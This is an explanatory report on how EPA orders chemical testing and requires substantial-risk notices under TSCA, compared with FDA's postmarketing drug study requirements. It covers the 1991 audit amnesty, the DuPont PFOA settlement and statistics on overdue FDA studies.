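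The order's schedule contains errors. It gives the deadline for the final plan as day 215 in one place and day 170 in another. The report on binding to soil is due on day 255, but EPA has until day 260 to accept a plan submitted on day 215, so the companies would need a quick answer or an extension. If EPA responds late, the companies' deadlines are extended automatically. Otherwise they must request an extension, generally at least 15 days before the deadline, and show that they contacted laboratories in good time.

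During a study, the companies send EPA regular updates and must report any departure from the plan within 72 hours of discovering it. The final report has to contain the data, including negative and statistically insignificant results. EPA assesses the quality of the data separately for each outcome, such as effects on the liver or fertility, and tells the companies when they have met a requirement.

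EPA said it would publish the order and the data in its public docket, subject to the law on trade secrets. If a chemical is on the market, TSCA generally bars companies from keeping its health and safety studies confidential. They can withhold details that would reveal how they make the chemical or the proportions of a mixture, and EPA can reject a report with most of its text blacked out. Some data also appear in ChemView, a public EPA database. The requirement to hand over the underlying data should spare EPA the difficulty it had with the European summary of the earlier rat study.

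A negotiated consent agreement can take the place of an order if the companies are willing to sign. EPA's *Data Development and Information Collection to Assess Risks* describes one with five makers of D4, a silicone used in personal care products. The companies agreed to sample water and sludge at treatment plants, and surface water, sediment and living things downstream. They finished in September 2017.

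### The burden on companies, and the results so far

Under the 2024 order, the companies that make the chemical and run tests must split a fee of $11,650, and EPA estimated that the average response would take 137 hours of reporting and record-keeping for each chemical. These figures exclude the laboratory work, which is likely to cost far more. EPA estimated that the quail study in the Vinyl Institute case would have cost almost 25 times the fee, and the companies named in the 2024 order may have to run several animal studies.

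The Bergeson & Campbell affiliate that manages testing consortia considers EPA's estimates too low. It also told EPA that glitches in the agency's online filing system had caused further delays.

The affiliate's examples are more informative than its general complaint, because they concern particular methods:

- All nine orders of January 2021 called for wiping workers' hands to measure how much of a chemical had reached the skin. The affiliate says that nobody had validated the method for this purpose, and that the equipment either did not suit the chemicals or was not on sale.
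- In 2022 EPA ordered two studies in which laboratory staff would add trans-1,2-dichloroethylene, a solvent, to water and measure its effects on midges living in the sediment. The affiliate doubted that the solvent's properties allowed such a test. EPA permitted a comparative trial, which the affiliate says confirmed its doubts.

The affiliate's clients pay for the tests, and its own account is the only source for the examples. But EPA's agreement to the trial suggests the agency took the objection seriously. Even if the affiliate is right about both methods, it has not shown how much EPA underestimates the total cost.

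As of April 2026, EPA listed no studies received under any of its five PFAS orders, the oldest from June 2022. The first-tier reports on 6:2 fluorotelomer acrylate were due by early November 2025. EPA posts studies only after reviewing them, so companies may have sent some that are not yet listed. EPA may also have extended deadlines. It has listed results from older orders, including solubility tests and workplace air measurements for the pigment in its first order, and a study of triphenyl phosphate's effects on sediment worms.

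### A study required after a drug's approval

A postmarketing requirement (PMR) usually begins with a paragraph in FDA's approval letter for the drug. FDA describes the study, cites the law that lets it require one, and sets dates. The letter goes to one company, the holder of the approval, so competitors usually don't share the cost.

In its report for fiscal year 2024, FDA says that it expects each schedule to contain three milestones:

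- submission of the final protocol, the document that sets out the study's design;
- completion of the study;
- submission of the final report.

Suppose FDA approves an arthritis drug in spring 2026 and wants to know whether it harms unborn children. The approval letter might require a study that follows women who become pregnant while taking it, with a final protocol due in December 2026, completion in December 2031 and a report a year later. The company would draft the protocol, and FDA would comment on points such as how many women to include, whom to compare them with and which birth defects to count. The two sides would probably have discussed the outline before approval, but they would settle the details afterwards, with the drug already on sale.

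By then FDA has lost the leverage it had before approval, and each month spent revising the protocol postpones a result that could reduce the company's sales. The protocol date limits this delay, because a company that misses it is behind schedule even if no later milestone is due yet. The company must also report its progress every year, or about every 180 days if the study is a confirmatory trial for a drug with accelerated approval.

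### When patients will not enroll

The rats and fish used in EPA-ordered tests are as easy to obtain after a chemical goes on sale as before. But a trial that randomly assigns patients to a new drug or another treatment may become much harder to run once the drug is on sale. Before approval, patients who want the drug can often get it only by joining a trial. After approval, any doctor can prescribe it, and patients who join a trial may be assigned the other treatment. Doctors who already believe the drug works may also be unwilling to have their patients assigned at random.

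Suppose a trial needs 600 patients, and the participating clinics see 1,000 suitable patients a year. If one in five agrees to join, the trial fills in three years. If approval reduces that to one in fifty, it takes 30 years, by which time doctors may have moved on to a better drug. For a rare disease, the clinics might see only 100 suitable patients a year, and at that lower rate the trial would take 300 years to fill.

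A company can look for patients in countries where the drug is not yet on sale, or propose a study that follows people who are already taking it. Following existing patients may be enough to detect a rare side effect, but it is weaker evidence that a drug works, because doctors choose who gets it. If no useful study is possible, FDA can release the company from the obligation. FDA also labels a study "released" when it would no longer be informative or when the company has formally withdrawn the drug's application. The label does not distinguish a trial that was never possible from one that became impossible because the company started late. Starting the trial before approval avoids most of this problem, and since 2022 FDA has been able to require this for accelerated approvals.

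### Preventing a company from testing its own product badly

In both systems the company pays for a study that could hurt its sales. The agencies differ in how much of the work they leave to it:

| | TSCA test order | Postmarketing requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Design | EPA chooses a published method and companies may propose changes | The company drafts a protocol and FDA comments |
| Payment | The recipients, often through a consortium | The company that holds the approval |
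| Conduct | A laboratory that the companies hire | The company or its contractors, often in hospitals and clinics |
| Subjects | Mostly cells and animals | Mostly patients |
| If the study proves impossible | EPA drops the test | FDA releases the company |

EPA requires companies to follow its good laboratory practice standards. Under these standards, laboratories must name a responsible study director, check their own work at set intervals and keep records that an inspector can follow. FDA adopted similar rules for animal studies in 1978, after its inspectors found careless and falsified work. Trials in people follow separate standards, including review by an ethics committee and the patients' informed consent.

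These rules make it harder to invent data or hide an animal's death, but they do not ensure that a study is sensitive enough to find harm. A drug trial can follow its protocol exactly and still be too small. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, researchers can be 95 percent confident only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. To have a good chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 patients. If FDA accepts a trial of 3,000, a company that prefers not to find such an effect does not need to falsify anything.

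The best protection is therefore to agree on the design before anyone knows the results. EPA goes further than FDA by choosing the method itself and refusing to count tests that start before it accepts the plan. This gives a company little room to choose a weak test, but EPA's own errors affect every study it orders. If the affiliate's account of the hand-wipe method is right, EPA made the same mistake for nine chemicals at once. FDA can adjust each study to the drug and its patients, but it relies more on its reviewers to notice when a company proposes a study that is unlikely to find anything.

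In both systems the company also chooses and pays the laboratory or contractor, which may want to please the company to get more business. Good laboratory practice and a fixed protocol don't remove that incentive, so agency staff have to examine the underlying data. Outside scientists can do so only if the agency publishes enough of it.

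## Reporting a substantial risk

EPA depends on section 8(e) of TSCA for anything that a company learns about its chemicals outside an ordered study. Congress passed the act soon after a scandal over vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. In January 1974, B.F. Goodrich disclosed that several of its workers had died of a rare liver cancer. Chemical makers had by then known for about a year that the gas caused tumors in rats.

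Unlike EPA's original power to require tests, section 8(e) needed no rule, and the duty took effect with the act on January 1, 1977, according to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. EPA published a policy statement in 1978 explaining how it interpreted the section, and EPA (2003) revised it. The statement is guidance, but a company that ignores it risks violating the statute, which is binding.

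### Who must report

Section 8(e) applies to anyone who manufactures, imports, processes or distributes a chemical in commerce. According to EPA's *Reporting Requirements*, small businesses, small volumes, exports, and research and development are not exempt. A company has to report only on chemicals it handles itself. If it has stopped making a chemical, it need not report what it learns about that chemical afterwards.

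Unions, trade associations and contract laboratories usually fall outside the duty. The laboratories are the most significant omission, because they are often the first to see a bad result. EPA's question-and-answer document *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)* places the responsibility on their clients. People outside the duty can send EPA a voluntary notice, but the agency received only about five a year between 2022 and 2024.

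The duty also applies personally to officers and employees who can appreciate what the information means. A company can relieve most of them of it by setting up an internal procedure and publicizing it. Under EPA's guidance, the procedure should at least

- tell staff what to report and to whom;
- warn them of the federal penalties for failing to report;
- inform them promptly in writing whether the company passed the information to EPA and, if it did not, that the law protects their right to do so themselves.

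Without such a procedure, each of these employees remains responsible until EPA has the information. The officers in charge of reporting are personally liable in either case.

### When a firm has obtained information

A company obtains information as soon as any officer or employee capable of appreciating its significance has it. If a toxicologist reads a laboratory's email on Monday and the vice president hears about it three weeks later, the company has had the information since Monday. EPA also treats a company as knowing what a prudent firm in its position could reasonably be expected to know.

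EPA says that section 8(e) does not require companies to search for information, make extraordinary efforts to acquire it or carry out risk assessments. But EPA does not accept negligence or intentional avoidance as an excuse, so a company cannot escape the duty to report by leaving a laboratory's report unopened.

### What "reasonably supports the conclusion" means

EPA defines a substantial risk as one of considerable concern because of how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. The more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure a company needs before it must report. The company may not consider the chemical's economic benefits or the cost of restricting it.

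The information does not have to prove that the risk exists. EPA wrote in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) that reasonable support "usually precedes the conclusion." It had found in enforcement cases that some companies were wrongly discounting serious results after weighing them against other evidence. EPA wanted companies to report such results before making that assessment.

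The evidence must still reliably link the effect to the chemical. It can come from animal experiments, studies of disease in groups of people, environmental monitoring, or medical reports on workers and consumers. A company may consider whether other evidence supports the result of a test on cells. A computer prediction is not reportable by itself, although EPA relied partly on one when it ordered tests of 6:2 fluorotelomer acrylate. Weak signs can also be reportable when combined. EPA's example is a group of exposed workers who feel dizzy, together with early experiments that show effects on the nervous system.

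Preliminary results count. So can draft reports and the small studies that laboratories run to choose doses for a larger one.

A company must report the most serious effects on human health even if it has no evidence that anyone was exposed to the chemical. EPA lists cancer, birth defects, mutations, death, and serious or prolonged incapacitation, and it treats damage to the nervous system similarly. The chemical's presence in commerce is enough evidence of exposure. In 1991 EPA added that companies should not use a lack of exposure as a reason to discount such findings for a chemical still in development.

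For less serious effects, the company has to consider exposure, based on how much of the chemical it makes, how people use it and how long it lasts in the environment. If a single swallowed dose of less than 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight kills half the test animals, EPA considers the result reportable whatever the exposure. If the dose that kills half is between 50 and 500 milligrams per kilogram, the company must consider exposure, and above 500 EPA does not expect a notice. Harm to wildlife is reportable only if significant exposure is at least possible.

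### Exemptions and the deadline

A company does not have to report

- information that it got entirely from an EPA study, another federal agency's official publication, a scientific journal or database, or the news;
- results that confirm a well-established effect of the chemical, for instance the same harm in the same species at a similar dose;
- findings that it will report on time under another law that EPA administers;
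- anything that it actually knows EPA has already been adequately told.

The exemption for published work assumes that EPA staff will come across it themselves.

EPA must receive the notice within 30 calendar days after the company obtains the information. Until 2003, EPA allowed 15 working days. Companies must report emergencies, such as a spill that seriously threatens people, by telephone at once. If a company learns more after sending a notice, it has 30 days to report the new information.

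### An unfinished animal study

Suppose a company makes a degreasing solvent and hires a laboratory to expose rats to the vapor for two years, starting in January 2026. After 12 months the laboratory examines ten rats from each group. It finds benign liver tumors in five of the ten rats on the highest dose and in none of the ten unexposed rats. If the solvent had no effect, all five rats with tumors would be in the high-dose group about one time in 60. The laboratory emails the figures to the company's toxicologist on March 1, 2027. The final report is due in mid-2028.

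The company must report because it makes the solvent, while the laboratory has no such duty. The company obtained the information on March 1, because the toxicologist could understand what the figures meant. The figures come from a controlled experiment, and the increase in tumors is statistically significant. EPA expects companies to report benign tumors on that basis, since they may become malignant. EPA also notes that laboratories often first see such increases at interim examinations. Because the concern is cancer, the level of exposure does not affect the duty to report.

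The toxicologist then checks whether the result is new. If an earlier published study had found the same tumors in the same strain of rat at the same dose, the company could treat the result as confirmation. It could not if the tumors now appeared at a much lower dose. If the toxicologist finds no earlier study, EPA must receive a notice by March 31, 2027, more than a year before the final report.

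EPA's guidance rejects three reasons a manager might give for waiting: the tumors are benign, rats may be a poor guide to people, and customers use the solvent in sealed machines. The manager also cannot wait to see whether the difference shrinks by the end of the study, because EPA does not let companies wait for conclusive evidence.

However, section 8(e) would not require the company to finish the study. If it stopped exposing the rats in April 2027, it would have to report only what it had already learned. A test order would require it to finish the study.

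### How many notices EPA receives

From 2022 to 2024, EPA received an average of 552 section 8(e) notices a year from about 35 companies, or roughly 16 per company. EPA estimates that each notice takes about 50 hours, including 45 for managers to review the data. At EPA's wage rates, this costs about $5,100 per notice, excluding the cost of the study itself.

EPA received 25,222 notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025. They range from short memos to full laboratory reports, according to EPA (2022), and often concern substances that no company yet makes commercially. EPA screens each notice, but it did not post them in its online database from 2019 until January 2022. In a recent consultation, 3M complained that EPA's guidance was confusing and outdated. EPA planned to publish a draft replacement for comment in 2026.

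### The Compliance Audit Program

By 1991, several enforcement cases had indicated to EPA that some companies were not reporting. Companies responded that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, and that its high penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. EPA denied changing its interpretation. It nevertheless offered companies a one-time chance to go through their files and submit what they should have reported earlier, on these terms:

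- A company paid $15,000 for each late study of effects in people and $6,000 for each other late study.
- No company paid more than $1 million in total.
- EPA gave up any further penalty for lateness on the studies submitted.
- The company decided which studies were reportable, but EPA could still pursue it for any that it wrongly held back.

The cap greatly reduced what companies with many unreported studies paid. A company reached it with its 167th animal study and paid nothing for any others.

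Industry negotiated better terms before the program began. The original agreement treated every submission as a violation of the law. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991), issued that April, let companies neither admit nor deny a violation. If a company broke the rule again, its submissions would together count as one earlier violation. EPA also moved the submission deadline from October 1991 to February 1992. To help companies decide what to send, EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting Guide* (1991) included an index of the agency's comments on past notices.

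According to most published accounts, companies turned in more than 10,000 studies. EPA announced settlements with 123 companies in October 1996.

The duty had been in force for 14 years when the program started, so this number suggests that companies had widely failed to report. If each study counted as one notice, about two-fifths of all the notices EPA has received came from this program. The other notices average about 310 a year. At that rate, companies would have filed some 4,400 notices before 1991, and late studies would have outnumbered timely notices by more than two to one.

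That estimate may be too high, because companies had good reason to submit doubtful studies. Submitting a study protected a company from larger penalties and cost nothing once the company reached the cap. EPA worried about a "data dump." The estimate may also be too low, because the program covered only companies that volunteered and EPA dropped a planned second phase on environmental contamination. Even if half the studies had not been reportable, companies would still have held back about as many reportable studies as they had reported on time.

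### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981, its supplier 3M told the company that PFOA had caused eye defects in the offspring of rats. DuPont moved women away from work with PFOA. It tested employees who were pregnant or had recently given birth, found PFOA in their blood, and learned that at least one had passed it to her fetus. Two of the seven babies in the company's records had eye defects. Seven births are too few to establish that PFOA caused the defects, but section 8(e) does not require proof.

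DuPont also found PFOA in local drinking water in 1984. In 1991 it set an internal guideline of one part per billion for water supplies, and that same year it measured a higher level in a supply near the plant.

EPA learned of these findings from Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a farmer whose cattle had been dying next to a DuPont landfill. Bilott obtained DuPont's documents through the farmer's lawsuit and sent them to EPA in March 2001, about 20 years after the blood tests.

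In July 2004, EPA filed a complaint alleging that DuPont should have reported that PFOA passed to the fetus and contaminated drinking water. EPA also accused DuPont of withholding toxicity data that the agency had requested under a waste law. A second complaint in December concerned blood tests of 12 people who lived near the plant, and EPA later added four more counts. DuPont maintained that it had complied with the law.

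The company settled in December 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability. It paid a civil penalty of $10.25 million, which was then the largest that EPA had ever obtained in an administrative case. It agreed to spend the other $6.25 million on two projects:

- $5 million to study whether nine of its fluorotelomer products, relatives of the chemical in the 2024 test order, could break down into PFOA;
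- $1.25 million for science education in schools near the plant.

Because DuPont settled, no judge decided whether it had been required to report. EPA's case on the blood tests fits its later guidance, under which companies should report blood results that reveal new exposure to a chemical known to be seriously toxic. EPA's case on the water may have been harder to prove, since EPA suspended its guidance on widespread contamination from 1991 to 2003. The statute still applied during those years, and DuPont had first found the contamination before 1991.

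DuPont could have submitted the 1981 blood results under the audit program for $15,000 at most. The case suggests that even a cheap amnesty may not get companies to report the findings they most want to keep private.

A separate lawsuit by residents produced much more new evidence about PFOA. Under a 2004 settlement, DuPont paid for a panel of three epidemiologists, who used health data from about 69,000 people. By 2012 the panel had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. If DuPont had sent EPA a notice in 1981, the agency would have had grounds to seek such research two decades earlier, though it might not have acted, because it was slow to require tests in those years.

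### FDA's 15-day reports

Drug companies have a similar duty, but it leaves them less room for judgment. They must send FDA an alert report within 15 calendar days of first hearing about any side effect that is both serious and unexpected. A side effect is serious if, for example, it kills a patient, threatens life, requires a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. It is unexpected if it is missing from the drug's label or is more severe than the label describes. If the label of an arthritis drug mentions only raised liver enzymes and a patient in Spain develops liver failure, the company must report the case.

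| | Section 8(e) notice | 15-day alert report |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk | A serious side effect in one patient that the label does not cover |
| Judgment about cause | The evidence must reliably link the effect to the chemical | None, if a doctor or patient volunteers the report |
| Deadline | 30 calendar days | 15 calendar days |
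| Afterwards | Send any later information | Investigate the case and report what the investigation finds |

When a side effect occurs in a study that the company runs after approval, the company has to report it within 15 days only if it sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. Companies report other side effects in periodic summaries. FDA also requires companies to review information from any source, including medical journals and foreign markets.

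These rules make it harder for a company to persuade itself that a case does not matter. An alert report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, so the company has less to lose by sending one. But FDA receives well over a million reports of side effects a year, and many describe illnesses that the drug did not cause. A section 8(e) notice usually contains a whole study, so EPA gets fewer, more informative reports, but it relies on companies to judge their own results fairly.

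The drug rules also require a company to produce some new evidence, because it must investigate each alert case. Section 8(e) would have required DuPont to report the blood results from 1981, but not to examine more babies.

### Does a duty to report discourage testing?

A company that must report bad results has a reason not to look for them. Suppose a study costs $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of finding a hazard. Finding it early would be worth $8 million to the company, because it could redesign the product before many people fell ill. If the company may keep the result secret, the expected value of the study is 0.2 × $8 million − $1 million = $0.6 million, so it runs the study. If it must report the hazard, and regulation and lost sales would cost it $5 million, the expected value is 0.2 × ($8 million − $5 million) − $1 million = −$0.4 million, so it drops the study and the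 public gets neither the warning nor the redesign.

With these figures, the duty to report discourages a study only if early knowledge of the hazard is worth between $5 million and $10 million to the company. Below that range, the company would not test even if it could keep the results secret, and above it, the company would test despite the duty. The objection is therefore sound in theory, but its importance depends on how many studies fall within the range.

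There is little direct evidence for this objection. Before the audit program, companies told EPA that high penalties discouraged them from reviewing old studies, and many came forward once EPA fixed and capped the penalties. This gives the objection some support, but the companies had an interest in lower penalties, and EPA was also threatening to pursue those that did not take part. Deciding whether to search old files is also different from deciding whether to start a new study.

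Only about 35 companies a year send notices. EPA says this is because larger companies can afford the toxicity tests that produce most reportable results. Small companies might test just as little if they had no duty to report, so the low number may not mean that the duty discourages testing.

Other evidence suggests that the duty does not stop companies from testing. They have sent notices for almost 50 years, and the thousands of unpublished studies that EPA collected under the High Production Volume Challenge show that they had tested many chemicals. EPA also says that many companies have told it they began further studies because of the results they reported, but it does not say how many. Companies that had already chosen to test are probably the least likely to be deterred. Nobody can count the studies that companies decided not to run, so the size of the deterrent effect is unknown.

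A duty to test answers much of the objection, because a company can no longer avoid bad results by not testing. In the example, the company would run the study if it expected to lose more than $0.4 million by refusing. The penalty can be smaller than the cost of the study because the company also gains from finding the hazard early.

That answer covers only studies that a regulator requires. A company deciding whether to run an additional study still faces the original incentive, and test orders may even strengthen it. EPA has used section 8(e) notices to help decide whether to order tests, so a company that reports one bad result may have to pay for several more studies. Reporting would carry less of this risk under an automatic rule such as REACH, which requires the same basic studies whatever the company has reported.

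## Counting overdue drug studies

A company can accept a duty to test and still take many years longer than it promised, or never finish the study. FDA's records are a good source on how often this happens, because the agency has published figures on studies done after approval for every fiscal year since 2002. At the end of June 2026, the newest count FDA listed was for fiscal year 2024, which ended on September 30, 2024. The agency released that count in April 2026 with a notice titled *Report on the Performance of Drug and Biologics Firms* (2026).

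By this count, 30 percent of open PMRs were off schedule, but the same records can also give 16 or 48 percent, depending on which studies are in the denominator.

### FDA's status labels

FDA gives every PMR and PMC one of seven labels:

| Label | Meaning | How FDA counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The study has not started, and its planned start date has not passed | Open, on schedule |
| Ongoing | The study is keeping to its original schedule or is ahead of it | Open, on schedule |
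| Submitted | The company has sent FDA a final report | Open, on schedule |
| Delayed | The study is behind its original schedule | Open, off schedule |
| Terminated | The company stopped the study early and has sent no final report | Open, off schedule |
| Fulfilled | FDA has told the company that the final report meets the obligation | Closed |
| Released | FDA has told the company that it no longer has to do the study | Closed |

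The maker of the arthritis drug must follow pregnant patients, with a final protocol due in December 2026 and a final report due in December 2032. If the protocol arrives in March 2027, FDA counts the study as delayed from January, before any patient could have enrolled. The study stays delayed even if FDA agrees that the company needs more time, because FDA generally judges studies by the original schedule. If the final report then arrives in 2035, three years late, FDA labels the study "submitted", which counts as on schedule, and then "fulfilled", but has no label for a study finished late.

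Pediatric studies have a more lenient rule. If FDA extends a study's deadline, it treats the new date as the original one, so a study that has been extended twice can still count as on schedule.

### Fiscal year 2024

On September 30, 2024, 402 companies had open PMRs or PMCs. Of the 1,636 open PMRs, 1,147 were on schedule and 489 were off schedule, nearly all of them delayed rather than terminated. FDA also breaks the figures down by the legal authority it used to require each study. The shares by authority below come from adding up its tables:

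| Reason for the study | Open PMRs | Pending | Off schedule | Share of open PMRs | Share without pending PMRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pediatric | 620 | 236 | 252 | 41% | 66% |
| Safety | 885 | 334 | 218 | 25% | 40% |
| Accelerated approval | 113 | 32 | 19 | 17% | 23% |
| Approval on animal evidence | 18 | 14 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 1,636 | 616 | 489 | 30% | 48% |

The last column leaves out pending studies because, by definition, they cannot be late. More than a third of all open PMRs were pending, and FDA counted all of them as on schedule. Almost half of the rest were off schedule. That share is the better guide to how companies perform once a study has a deadline to miss. The 30 percent figure is the share of FDA's entire current list that is off schedule.

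The pediatric figure is the most striking because FDA had already reset the deadlines of the studies it had extended. Almost all of the late pediatric studies concerned conventional drugs. About 49 percent of open pediatric PMRs for these drugs were off schedule, compared with 12 percent for biologics such as vaccines and antibodies. FDA does not explain the difference.

A count of open studies also gives late ones extra weight, because a study drops off the list when FDA accepts it, while a late one stays on year after year. Of the 489 off-schedule PMRs, 162 dated from before October 2017, so they were at least seven years old. FDA also reports on all the PMRs it has required since then, including closed ones, and 325 of those 2,091, or 16 percent, were delayed. But 252 of the 2,091 were less than a year old, and only two of those 252 had had time to fall behind.

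Following a single year's studies avoids both problems. FDA established 316 PMRs in fiscal year 2018, and companies made 100 PMCs that year. Six to seven years later, they stood as follows:

| Status in September 2024 | PMRs from 2018 | PMCs from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 112 (35%) | 69 |
| Released | 64 (20%) | 13 |
| Submitted | 19 (6%) | 6 |
| Ongoing | 33 (10%) | 2 |
| Pending | 13 (4%) | 0 |
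| Delayed | 75 (24%) | 10 |
| Total | 316 | 100 |

Only 35 percent of the 2018 PMRs were fulfilled, although FDA uses them as its example when it writes that most PMRs from the earlier years were fulfilled. Fulfilled was the most common of the seven labels, but its share was no higher than 40 percent in any year since 2018. Counting releases, FDA had closed 56 percent of the 2018 PMRs, but more than a third of the closed ones had ended without the required study.

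Companies had fulfilled about twice as large a share of the commitments as of the PMRs, although they had no legal duty to carry out the commitments. The two groups contain different studies, so this gap does not show that legal duties are useless. The PMRs include pediatric trials that companies may not start until adults have tried the drug, and FDA does not separate the 2018 group by the legal authority behind each requirement.

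When FDA releases a company from a required study, it sometimes replaces the requirement with a revised one. In fiscal year 2024, FDA closed 237 postmarketing requirements. Companies had fulfilled 156 of them, and FDA released the other 81, issuing a revised requirement in 19 of those cases. A revised requirement is a new entry with new dates, so any lateness under the old one is no longer counted.

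The labels can also be out of date. When a company's yearly progress report is missing, FDA relies on the latest information it has, so a study listed as ongoing may have stalled months earlier. In fiscal year 2024, companies owed FDA 750 of these reports, each of which could cover several studies. They submitted 583 on time and 66 late, and did not submit the other 101 during the year.

### The backlog of 2007

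Congress asked for a separate count in the 2007 law that let FDA require safety studies. FDA was to review its whole backlog every year and decide which studies to revise or eliminate. It defined the backlog as the 1,636 PMRs and PMCs open on September 27, 2007, whether late or not. FDA coincidentally had the same number of open PMRs in September 2024, but the two groups barely overlap.

The first review found that FDA's records understated how many studies were finished and how many were delayed. The records listed 63 percent of the studies as pending and 7 percent as delayed. Contractors from the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton went through annual reports, letters and internal memos and, according to FDA, concluded that only 14 percent were pending and 15 percent were delayed. Companies had already sent final reports for another 36 percent, and 14 percent had been fulfilled.

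FDA has since reduced the backlog almost to nothing. FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* gives the history of the 1,553 or so studies that belong to its drug center, which handles most medicines:

| Review | Open | Fulfilled | Released | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (published 2009) | 1,226 | 209 | 47 | 69 |
| Third (fiscal year 2010) | 658 | 701 | 191 | 0 |
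| Seventh (fiscal year 2014) | 209 | 1,018 | 327 | 0 |
| Seventeenth (end of 2024) | 28 | 1,119 | 406 | 0 |

Counting the 83 studies at its center for vaccines and other biologics, FDA had closed 1,602 of 1,636 studies, or 98 percent. But it had released 406 of the 1,525 that its drug center closed, or 27 percent, and only 2 of the 77 that its biologics center closed. FDA does not say in the review why it released particular studies.

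The drug center made most of its progress early, closing 1,345 studies by the seventh review and only 180 in the ten reviews since. Part of the early progress was paperwork, since companies had already finished many of the studies and were waiting for FDA to assess them. Across the two centers, 18 studies were still delayed more than 17 years after Congress asked for the review. In the ninth review, FDA discovered that it had mistakenly recorded 12 released studies as fulfilled.

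### Two audits by the Inspector General

The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) audits FDA and the department's other agencies. Its 2006 report, *FDA's Monitoring of Postmarketing Study Commitments*, covered 2,353 studies of drugs that FDA had approved from fiscal year 1990 to 2004. Companies had agreed to 91 percent of these studies at FDA's request, and the law required the rest.

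The auditors concluded that FDA could not readily tell whether the studies were making progress. They examined the annual reports that companies owed in fiscal year 2004:

- Of 336 reports due, 27 never came and 92 contained nothing about open studies. Some stated that the company had no open studies when it did.
- FDA staff had checked only 65 of the remaining 217, and five of its review divisions had checked none.
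- Of the 788 studies that the auditors could match to FDA's database, 39 percent lacked at least one required item, such as the study's status.

The database held a start date for only 6 percent of the studies and an original completion date for only 21 percent. The auditors could determine whether companies had met their deadlines for only 18 of the 145 studies fulfilled that year. Three were on time or early, and the other 15 were late by about five months on average. Eighteen studies are too few to conclude much about the rest, especially as studies with complete records may well be the better-run ones.

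The FDA disagreed with the conclusion and pointed to improvements under way, but agreed that it should improve its database and check the reports. The auditors replied that their findings were correct for the period they had reviewed.

The second audit, HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Is Issuing More Postmarketing Requirements, but Challenges with Oversight Persist* (2016), covered the 1,256 PMRs that FDA issued for conventional drugs from fiscal year 2008 to 2014. FDA issued just over half of them under its new power to require safety studies. The auditors found 90 PMRs delayed in 2014, which was 11 percent of the 825 still open. They reported this as 7 percent of all the PMRs. About a third of the delayed studies were one year behind, slightly more were two years behind, and 24 were three to five years behind.

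The 2016 audit is also one of the few sources that give FDA's reasons for releasing companies from studies. Of the 140 studies released, 55 were not feasible, 49 had been superseded by another study, 27 were no longer needed, and 9 involved drugs the company was not marketing. So over a third of the releases left FDA's question unanswered because nobody could do the study. The audit does not report how many of those 55 were feasible when FDA first asked for them.

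Record-keeping had improved but was still unreliable. FDA had reviewed 87 percent of the annual reports it received, up from 30 percent in the first audit. But 19 percent of the reports did not give identification numbers for the studies they described. FDA's tracking system did not warn staff about overdue reports, so they kept their own lists. FDA had last updated the status of 63 open studies in fiscal year 2012 or earlier.

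Old entries of this kind can make delays look worse than they are. The auditors asked FDA to look into eight studies that appeared to be four or five years late, and in May 2016 FDA answered that only one was still delayed. Old entries can also hide a delay if a company falls behind and nobody records it. The auditors recommended a standard reporting form and a better tracking system, and the HHS Office of Inspector General marked both as implemented in March 2024, almost eight years later.

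### Independent studies of completion

Researchers outside FDA have mostly chosen a group of studies and followed it, as with the 2018 PMRs above. The best-known example, *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017), used one of FDA's annual reports to check the status of the 614 PMRs that FDA had established in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed 54 percent, had not started 20 percent, and had the remaining quarter under way or delayed, according to a summary by MedShadow, a health website.

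FDA replied that 88 percent of all PMRs were progressing on their original schedules in fiscal year 2015. According to a Reuters Health report on the dispute in The Rheumatologist, 9 percent of the 614 studies were delayed. The two sides therefore agreed on how many studies were late but disagreed about those that had not started. FDA counted these as on schedule if the planned start date was still ahead, whereas Woloshin and colleagues counted them as unfinished after the drugs had been on the market for five or six years.

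Both counts are correct, but a schedule can allow too much time. Woloshin and colleagues wanted FDA to base its deadlines on how long similar studies had taken, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. They also asked FDA to publish its reasons for releasing companies from required studies, and acknowledged that FDA's oversight had improved since 2007. FDA did not directly answer these suggestions. The Rheumatologist quotes it as saying that advances in science and changes in standards of care can affect whether a study is feasible or needed.

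FDA rightly warns against comparing its percentages from different years, because the mix of open studies changes every year. The drop from 88 percent for 2015 to 70 percent for 2024 therefore does not by itself show that companies have become slower. For the same reason, FDA's yearly reports cannot show whether its oversight is working.

Wallach, Egilman and colleagues (2018), in *Timeliness of Postmarket Studies for New Pharmaceuticals Approved Between 2009 and 2012*, started with newly approved drugs instead of FDA's list of studies. FDA approved 110 new drugs and biologics in those four years, 97 of them with at least one PMR. Of the 437 PMRs, 110 called for a new clinical trial. FDA's approval letters often described these trials only briefly, and companies did not consistently enter them in the public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, so it is hard for an outsider to find the trial meant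 to meet a given requirement.

When researchers can match a commitment to its trial's public results, they can measure how late the results were, which FDA's labels do not show. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* did this for 22 trials that companies had agreed to run. For 18 of them, the results appeared on the registry or in a journal a median of 13 months after the date by which the company had promised FDA its report. FDA may not have waited that long, because a company may have sent its report before making the results public.

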